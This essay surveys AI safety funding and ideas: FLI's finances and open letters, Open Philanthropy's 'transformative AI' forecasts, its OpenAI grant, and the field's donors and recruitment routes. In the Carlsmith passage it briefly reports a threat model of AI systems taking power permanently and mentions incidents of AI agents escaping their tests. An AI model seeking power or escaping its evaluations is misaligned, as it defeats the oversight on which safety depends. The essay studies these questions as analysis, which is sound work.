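FLI could afford to campaign on this scale because of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. Much of it was Shiba Inu, a joke currency that its creators had sent him unsolicited.

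The $665.8 million is the number of tokens multiplied by their price, but selling that many pushes the price down. If selling each tenth of the holding cut the price by 10%, the whole sale would fetch about 65% of the quoted value. FLI still raised a great deal. CoinDesk (2026) wrote that FLI was deploying hundreds of millions of dollars. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* records a $162.6 million grant to establish a related charity, the Lightcone Foundation. This is consistent with Siviq's figure of $163.3 million for the foundation's 2022 revenue.

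Some of that money now comes back to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its audited *Financial Statements* show that Lightcone gave it $45.2 million in 2025, about 99% of its income. FLI spent $46.2 million that year, up from roughly $17 million in 2024. This included $26.7 million on grants, $5 million on payroll, and $5.8 million on marketing and communications, which was nearly as much as Musk contributed to the entire 2015 research round.

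FLI's public list of grants for 2025 has only eight entries, totalling $7.08 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The largest were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The accounts do not name the recipients of the other $19.6 million. FLI's *2025 grants* also describes support for film and television about AI, and for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project on marriage and child well-being. FLI has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme. The only funding now open to applications is for people who make videos and other online content about AI safety.

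In February 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI rules in the United States. In March it published shared principles with conservative and progressive groups, and began working with Florida's state agencies on harms from AI companion apps. That month Buterin, who had raised concerns privately several times, said publicly that some of FLI's work made him uncomfortable, though the shared principles had "heartened" him. His gift was unconditional, and FLI says on its *Finances* page that he has no role in its decisions. It also says there that it takes no money from companies trying to build AGI, including Musk's.

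### What the signatures show about expert opinion

The heads of the leading AI companies signed statements that required nothing of them, but not those that would have required them to stop development.

| Date | Request | Signatures | Heads of leading AI developers who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Over 70 at launch, later over 8,000 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (DeepMind) |
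| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months above GPT-4's level | Over 1,100 at launch, 27,565 by May | None |
| May 2023 | Making extinction risk a global priority | Over 350 at launch | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | 71,390 by July 2026 | None |

The 2015 signatories were asking for more money for research that many of them did. Russell and several others signed in January and won grants in July. Musk had not yet announced the grant programme when they signed, so the grants don't make them insincere. Such a mild request also attracts people who disagree about nearly everything else. Oren Etzioni signed, although he did not share Bostrom's fears.

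The growing totals are also weak evidence of what experts think. By the time AI Magazine reprinted the first letter, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. Nor can a count of signatures show what share of AI researchers agree with a letter, since those who didn't sign may reject it, dislike one paragraph or never have seen it. A survey that puts the same question to a random sample of researchers is a much better guide to opinion in the profession.

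The signatures are not fully independent. Russell and Bengio signed all four texts, and FLI consulted both of them when it wrote the pause letter. At least seven of that letter's prominent signatories were FLI founders, directors or staff. FLI's eight listed grants for 2025 include $1 million to HITRECORD, a media company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed that year's statement. The grant isn't evidence that he signed for money, but it is relevant to whether he counts as an independent voice. FLI also admitted that somebody had maliciously added false names to the pause letter before publication, and that some real signatories had since hedged. The Center for AI Safety avoided false signatures by confirming each one by email or in person.

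Some critics objected that the letters advertise the companies they warn about, because saying a product might end humanity implies that it is very powerful. The pause letter's evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive" came from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and from a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose work on the risks of language models the letter also cites, accused the letter of spreading hype and distracting from harm that companies were already doing. FLI replied that present harms mattered too, and that AI systems were growing more powerful whatever people called them. Later models have been more powerful, as FLI claimed, but its warnings can still attract investors to the companies that build them.

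Advertising doesn't explain why Hinton signed, since he had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks. The chief executives' motives are harder to judge. An executive who wanted only publicity would sign the statement on extinction and refuse the pause, but so would one who was truly frightened and thought that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful rival.

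## Open Philanthropy and the idea of transformative AI

After helping to pay for the Future of Life Institute's research grants in 2015, Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to spend a much larger share of its money on AI. The foundation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz and Tuna provided most of its money. Open Philanthropy also paid for work on global health and farm animals, so it needed a way to compare a technology that didn't exist yet with problems that were already causing suffering.

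### A definition by effect

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a second definition with three tests, any one of which is enough. AI passes the first if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit with such a transition. It passes the second if it could do most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or work earning over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. The third covers technologies built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if they become the main cause of such a transition.

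Karnofsky judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply. That depends directly on a machine's effect on society rather than its resemblance to a human mind, so he could set aside whether machines would be conscious. The definition of transformative AI also covers more ways for AI to matter than the definitions of AGI or superintelligence do, which makes it easier to satisfy. Karnofsky says the number of possible paths to transformative AI was important to his forecast of when it might arrive.

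This way of thinking about AI had a precedent. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that in 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, discussed the effects of machines that could replace people in any role in an organisation, and did so in purely economic terms. But the new term caused confusion. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) notes that some people used it for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for much more drastic ones.

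Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" to mean AI that could bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved there after running MIRI, charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he writes that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because business talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller.

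Some hypothetical systems show how the terms differ. An AI that could read the biological literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, but couldn't run a shop, would be neither AGI nor a superintelligence. It would still be transformative if it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An AI that matched people at every intellectual task but cost $10,000 an hour would be AGI, but it would fail the test about jobs because few employers would use it. A superintelligence that its makers kept sealed in a laboratory would fail the rough definition because it would change nothing, though it could meet the detailed one, which depends on what AI systems are capable of.

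AI in late 2026 is a hard case for the idea of transformative AI. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as the company explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A month later the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The 0.3% comes from construction and equipment, which would add to GDP for a while even if nobody used the computers. So AI can now outdo the best mathematicians on some famous problems, but its measured effect on the economy is far smaller than that of the Industrial Revolution.

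That verdict could change even if the AI systems do not, because the definition counts the AI that sets off a transition, and the transition can take decades. Muehlhauser notes that the foundation did not necessarily expect the full effects by its forecast date, only that they might be more or less locked in by then. Historians in 2060 could therefore decide that transformative AI already existed in 2026. This makes the term more useful for choosing what to fund than for checking whether a forecast was right.

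### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

According to the *Coefficient Giving* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, which uses the foundation's present name, it looks for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. The argument for doing so starts from the premise that money should go wherever the next dollar does the most good. Its second premise is that this depends on three quantities:

- Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
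- Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve by increasing the resources devoted to it by 1%.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. It is high when few people are already working on the problem.

Multiplying the three gives the good done per dollar, because the other units cancel. If any of them is zero, the next dollar does no good.

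AI risk looked extremely neglected in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and counted a couple of newer organisations. If the whole field spent $5 million a year, an extra $1 million would be a 20% increase. If each 1% increase in resources solves 0.001% of the problem, that money would solve 0.02% of it. And if solving the whole problem would remove a 1% chance of eight billion deaths, saving 80 million lives on average, the extra $1 million would save 16,000 lives on average. On these assumptions, it looks far better than giving the same money to a malaria charity that saves 200 people with it.

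But if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and the research is a tenth as effective, the figure falls to 160 and the malaria charity does more good. If each of the three inputs could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be a thousand times too high or too low.

The estimate of importance is a guess about an event that has never happened. A donor who also counts future generations can make it almost as large as they like, as in Bostrom's arithmetic. Karnofsky had previously argued against spending money on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and he wrote in 2016 that being unable to prove a probability is very low does not make it reasonably high. He therefore relied on his estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. That estimate resolves only part of the problem, because a donor also needs to estimate the chance that such AI would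 cause a disaster and the chance that a grant would prevent it.

Tractability is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe 0.001% of a solution. It could even be negative. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, made language models easier to control and turned them into products people wanted to buy. A donor who paid for that work may have reduced one risk while speeding up the race to build more capable systems.

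A problem may be neglected because nobody has noticed it, or because most people who looked at it thought it hopeless or imaginary. In the second case, the lack of interest is evidence that importance or tractability is low, but under the formula it raises the problem's priority. Neglectedness also depends on who counts as working on the problem. AI companies pay many engineers to make their models follow instructions, and including them would make the field look much less neglected. The field has grown whether or not they are included. Manifund estimates that the foundation alone gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. If the whole field spent $500 million a year, the same $1 million would save 160 lives in the example above, even with no change in the danger.

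### How the foundation researched its premises

Karnofsky based his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 mostly on conversations. He had read surveys of AI researchers but thought many of the answers were off the cuff. He put more weight on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and with three other young researchers. The six drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not yet do. Karnofsky would have lowered his estimate if the list had been long and varied, or had clearly required decades of trial and error. The six did not see it that way, and their combined opinions pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

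For comparison, he gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, so he wasn't simply assigning 10% to anything he couldn't rule out.

Karnofsky also told readers that the three advisers were close friends and not a representative sample, and that he didn't expect to convince outsiders with conversations they couldn't read. People who already find a technology exciting or frightening may be more willing to spend months discussing it. But the advisers' main technical guess has held up well. They thought deep learning might be enough for better-than-human performance in many fields, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, and the systems that now prove theorems are still deep neural networks.

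From 2020 the foundation's staff put more of their reasoning in writing. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the best-known result, estimates when someone will be able to afford to train a transformative system. Cotra made the concept more measurable by defining transformative AI as AI that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year.

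Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, using the brain as a guide. Joseph Carlsmith, in another report for the foundation, had judged that 10^15 calculations a second were probably enough to match a human brain. A person of about 30 has lived for 10^9 seconds, so their brain has performed roughly 10^24 calculations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10^41. She gave the most weight to estimates in between, which were based on how much training a neural network would need if it computed about as much per second as a brain.

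Cotra expected the computation that a dollar buys to double about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two or three years. She forecast that somebody would be willing to spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and that this budget would double every two years until it reached about 1% of the richest country's GDP. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable when the cost of training it falls within that budget.

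Suppose that training needs 10^32 calculations and that a dollar bought 10^17 in 2020. Training would then have cost $10^15 in 2020, more than ten times the world's yearly output. If cheaper hardware and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, the cost falls fourfold in that time and meets Cotra's budget in about 2037, at around $70 billion. Needing a hundred times more computation delays the date by only about five years. If the trends continue, the model can therefore turn enormous uncertainty about the brain into a range of a few decades.

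After weighing the anchors, Cotra gave a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. By then she had adopted a less demanding threshold, AI that could automate AI research, and had seen deep learning continue to improve as systems grew. Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and evolution use computation so differently from engineers that the amounts they use are a poor guide to what engineers will need. The model assumes that enough computation, with ordinary progress in algorithms, will produce the required abilities. If the obstacle is a missing idea, it may not matter much when people can afford the computation.

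Neither date has arrived, but the median of 2050 already looks late. AI systems write most of Anthropic's code, and machines have settled more open mathematical problems than mathematicians expected by now. But world economic growth is far below 20%, so the report's own test has not been met. Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10% by 2036 has held up better, partly because a lower bound is hard to disprove.

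Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assesses how dangerous advanced AI might be, rather than when it will arrive. It divides the argument into six steps, from whether people will be able to build capable, goal-directed systems by 2070 to whether such systems would take power permanently. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together, these give about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Readers can change one number and see how the total changes, but dividing a story into many uncertain steps can make it look less likely than it is if there are other routes to the same disaster. Incidents of AI agents escaping their tests support the step about seeking power, but do not show how far such behaviour would go.

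In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson argued that growth above 30% a year was plausible this century if AI could replace human workers, because a richer economy could then build more AI workers and researchers. In 2023 he estimated that AI would probably take about three years to go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. Explosive growth has not occurred so far. AI took over research work at Anthropic in 2026 fast enough to suggest that a three-year transition is possible, but a software company is an easy place to automate.

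The foundation paid for research into whether its own spending made sense, and its staff had little to gain from concluding that it did not. But they published their assumptions in enough detail for critics to attack them, and Cotra publicly revised her estimate by ten years.

### $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017 the foundation granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with a larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the main benefit would come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would join the board, oversee safety and governance work with another member, and visit about once a week. The foundation received no shares.

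Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A seat on OpenAI's board would also let the foundation respond to events it couldn't predict. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

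The page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships had helped Karnofsky learn about AI, but made it harder for outsiders to trust his judgement of OpenAI.

Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI's real gain was an endorsement from a funder known for caring about safety. That October, MIRI received an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The endorsement is hard to value, but it may have reassured researchers who worried about joining a company trying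 to build AGI.

A more serious charge is that the grant helped to speed up the technology the foundation feared. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant had gone through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The participant thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. It already existed, and its first backers had promised up to $1 billion. The participant thought it more likely that, without the grant, OpenAI would have raised money again sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier.

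Another participant replied that research at the frontier is partly luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1% chance of a winning ball. With no other money, $30 million would buy a 26% chance of at least one winner. If OpenAI already had enough for 300 draws, its chance would be about 95%, and the grant would raise it to about 96%. The size of the grant's effect therefore depends on how easily OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere. Its backers had promised funding, which makes a small effect more plausible, but they might not have paid all of it.

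If the money mattered little, the case for the grant depends on the board seat. Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. The participant who defended the grant could say only that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that influence on a board is hard to establish and perhaps legally difficult to discuss. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic. The foundation was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but there is much less evidence that its $30 million and four years on the board changed OpenAI's direction.

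### A new name and donated shares

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It had begun to advise a wider group of donors, and its *Our Structure* lists the Good Ventures Foundation as one of several bodies that award the grants it recommends. Moskovitz and Tuna still provide most of the money.

Many new donors are likely to come from AI companies. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The Next Web objects that the money for restraining AI would come from the same handful of companies. Many safety organisations could lose their funding together if the companies' shares collapsed, and would depend more on people who had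 become rich from the technology if the shares rose.

Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic and served as a non-voting observer on its board, is an example of the conflict. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article. According to the article, he and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A slowdown could reduce the value of his former stake. But his and Tuna's spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who controls the shares or how the nonprofit will spend the proceeds.

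Coefficient adopted a more open policy for its own investments in October 2026. It will donate any shares it receives in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy independent, so by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars under this policy by the end of 2027.

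The policy removes the most obvious incentive, since Coefficient will no longer risk losing money on AI shares if the rules it recommends slow the companies down. It could still have some interest in the shares' value, because it has supported the malaria charity for 15 years. If it planned to give the charity $100 million and the shares brought in $60 million, it could give $40 million and spend the other $60 million elsewhere. But the charity says it could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years, so Coefficient would have little reason to cut its own grants.

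The policy doesn't cover a donor's personal fortune or people's loyalty to friends at a company. Coefficient Giving also tells staff to disclose gifts worth more than $50 and to get approval before accepting outside payments. Neither rule would have prevented the main conflict over the OpenAI grant, which involved a shared house and an engagement rather than shares or gifts.

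## Who funds the AI safety community and how it recruits

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of human control. In 2015 the field consisted of a few small institutes. In 2026 Coefficient Giving alone plans to spend $1 billion on AI and other catastrophic risks, and a newcomer can go from a first course to a full-time job on donors' money. When people in this community agree that AI is dangerous, it matters whether they reached that view independently or donors picked people who already held it.

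### An epistemic community, more or less

An epistemic community is a network of people who share expert methods, standards of evidence and policy aims. The usual example is the atmospheric scientists who helped persuade governments in the 1980s to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The AI safety community differs from a lobby, whose members need not believe what they argue and will drop an argument that stops helping their client. Most AI safety researchers seem to believe what they say, and some, like Nate Soares, arrange their finances around those beliefs. A social movement accepts anyone who supports the cause, as the Future of Life Institute did when it collected signatures against superintelligence from broadcasters and clergy. A research job in AI safety, however, usually requires technical skill and a good knowledge of the arguments.

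AI safety resembles an ordinary academic field but lacks some of the usual institutions. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased hiring software. They took the ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. Because no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, they gathered many of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. New safety work often appears first as a preprint or a blog post.

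Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is checking other people's results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

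Members of the AI safety community share a goal but not a policy. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a description of them as people who want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" caused by machine learning, and contrasts this with a broader meaning of safety that covers any harm from AI. *aog's Shortform* distinguishes a group around MIRI and LessWrong, which wants to pause or stop AI development, from one around Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, which works on practical safety techniques. The community therefore fits the definition of an epistemic community in its aims and expertise, but less well in its standards of evidence and hardly at all in its policy.

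### How the community sustains itself

The description of the members' goal comes from "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who worked together at Princeton. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet studies journal *First Monday*. The researchers asked how the community develops and sustains itself. They began in 2022 with grants from the FTX Future Fund, a new and very rich donor, and traced the ideas behind them. The study is qualitative, so it describes practices and doesn't count how many people hold each belief.

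Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists four places the researchers studied, the first of which was online community-building through web forums and career advice. *Superintelligence* and introductions to effective altruism served as a shared reading list. Many recruits had studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that LessWrong moderators read every newcomer's first post before it appears, and that readers then vote posts up or down. This filtering keeps out a lot of careless writing, but it can discourage people who reject the forum's assumptions.

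The second was forecasting, which turns a vague worry into a date or probability that others can quote. The third was research papers. People often posted these on forums without peer review, and others built on them within days or weeks. This speed suits a subject that changes quickly, but a mistake can spread before anyone checks it.

The community also recruited through prize competitions. A prize gets people outside the community to spend time on a question the funder has chosen, and the funder pays only the winners. A competition can also invite disagreement. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its staff's minds about AI.

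Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these activities reinforce one another, and that members who take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations carry the ideas with them. A student might read a forecast on a forum, enter a competition about it, get career advice from someone they met there and end up at an AI company. Some people stay more for the community than for the beliefs. In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed told Hendrix about meeting people in effective altruist clothing who said "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Others hardly noticed the ideas, including some computer science professors who used Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

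The study can't show how many minds these activities changed, because it has no comparison with similar people who never encountered them. Starting from the Future Fund's grants also makes the community look more uniformly longtermist, because the fund chose grantees partly for their work on longtermist causes. The special issue was insular too. Its editors told Hendrix that the contributors, who were all writing critically about AI and power, had reviewed one another's papers.

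### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. Their paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the keywords in their papers, then looked at who had written together among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

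The paper reports that 83.1% of links joined two people on the same side. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. If the same people had paired up at random, about half the links would still have been between people on the same side, so 83% is higher than chance would produce, but by less than it first appears.

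That arithmetic has no category for authors who do both, yet the paper classifies 51% of the 4,564 as "mixed". Roytburg and Miller must have left these people out of the 83.1% or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the headline figure doesn't show that half the field does both.

Another problem with the labels is that two people who wrote their only two papers together have the same keywords, so the method always puts them on the same side. The method itself therefore produces some of the measured separation. A different test also showed a modest gap. In that test, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

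Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads or argues with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both safety and ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community's work appears. Their study supports the claim that safety and ethics researchers often work separately, but it has no funding data, so it can't show whether donors keep them apart.

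### The main funders

Manifund, a platform for public grant applications that also tracks other donors, published these estimates in November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
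| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Rich donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
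| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | About $10 million | The German investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Users of its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Donations and a predecessor's remaining money |

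Coefficient accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 column's total of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. In 2025 it accounted for 72% of $566 million. So the field still depends heavily on one funder, but less than it did a year earlier.

These shares are rough. Some rows overlap, since Coefficient gives money to BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If a quarter of it went to risks other than AI, Coefficient's share of the AI money would be about 47%. Several other figures for 2026 are targets, and Longview has since taken down the page with its $200 million figure.

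Besides funding Coefficient, Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Tallinn, the early MIRI donor, supplied the other $34 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its grants in an unusual way. Applicants usually start by requesting a quick "speculation grant". About 40 people each have a budget of $400,000–500,000 for these grants and can approve them on their own judgement. An applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in the next main round. In that round, a small group of part-time evaluators, twelve in 2026, each estimate how much good each applicant would do with successive amounts of money. For example, an evaluator might judge that a laboratory's first $200,000 is the best use of money in the round, but that its next $200,000 would do less good than a first grant to another applicant. Software turns these estimates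 into a proposed division of the money, and the funders decide how far to follow it.

This system gives influence to people who aren't rich, but the outcome can be hard to predict. The fund split its 2026 main round into three tracks. It expected to recommend $2–4 million in the Freedom track but recommended $31 million, nearly half of the round's $63 million. The organisation that runs the process admitted that it had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and delays, and that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund did not go forward. Nine outside groups can comment on disputed grants but can't vote.

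### The donor who disappeared

The FTX Future Fund showed the risk to grantees of relying on one fortune. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, started the fund with part of his wealth in 2022. It quickly became a major supporter of longtermist work, including AI safety. That November, FTX went bankrupt after customers tried to withdraw money it didn't have. The fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received the money it had promised them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

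A cautious grantee could have kept some savings, but the other harms were hard to avoid. People who had left jobs for promised grants had no salary, and groups that had already received money risked having to return it to FTX's creditors. They had also improved the reputation of FTX's founder, who turned out to be a fraud.

While working on the study, Ahmed asked her co-authors why it would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. The community grew instead, partly because Open Philanthropy was still funding it. Its ideas and friendships had never depended entirely on Bankman-Fried.

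Suddenly losing Coefficient would be a bigger shock, but less dangerous than it would have been a year ago. According to Manifund's figures, the other funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026, about 50% more than the whole group gave in 2025. However, $250 million of that would come from a foundation whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so the money is less secure than it looks.

### From a course to a job

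BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2022, teaches courses in AI safety and offers "rapid grants" of up to $20,000. A software engineer who takes a course and becomes convinced that the problem is serious could apply for a grant to run a small experiment. The application takes about 15 minutes, and applicants get an answer within five days on average. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,181 of these grants, averaging about $3,000.

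The experiment goes well, so Priya applies for a career transition grant to leave her job. This application takes 45 minutes, and the average wait is 12 days. BlueDot had made 95 such grants, averaging about $59,000, which might cover several months of living costs and study. She then wins a place at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. After the fellowship, she joins a safety non-profit that gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

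Coefficient's money could support Priya at every stage, even if she never applies to Coefficient herself. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, over a third of the $71 million that BlueDot says it has raised. In September 2026 it also transferred its career grants programme to BlueDot, with money to run it. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to have about 50 within a year.

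The number of grants doesn't measure how many people changed careers because of them, since some recipients might have done so without funding. The grants probably matter most to people such as an engineer with children and a mortgage, who might be less able to make the move unaided than one with large savings. Fast grant decisions also make trying the field much easier than starting a PhD.

Some people inside the community criticise how it recruits. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* discusses what it calls the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. If everyone acted on this argument, nobody would do the research. *guneyulasturker's Quick takes* reports a common view that the system focuses too much on producing researchers.

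The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who know about AI and other technologies, and its fellowships pay them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding these fellowships while Congress was considering how to regulate AI. Critics told Politico that the fellows could draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing and towards rules that would suit the leading AI companies, with which Open Philanthropy had ties. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation.

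That is only a partial answer, because a separate organisation still knows what its main funder cares about. But paying for experts in Congress is an old practice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists there since the 1970s, and members can ignore their advice. This case differs because the donor had a definite view on the policy the experts were advising on. Jacob Metcalf, a programme director at the research institute Data & Society who co-edited the special issue that included Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He asked how many other views that money might be crowding out. A congressional office that can't afford its own AI specialist may hear only from the one a donor provides.

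### Does the money select for agreement?

Critics worry that this funding makes belief in AI risk look more common among experts than it otherwise would. They reason from the premise that a few donors supply most of the money, which Manifund's figures support.

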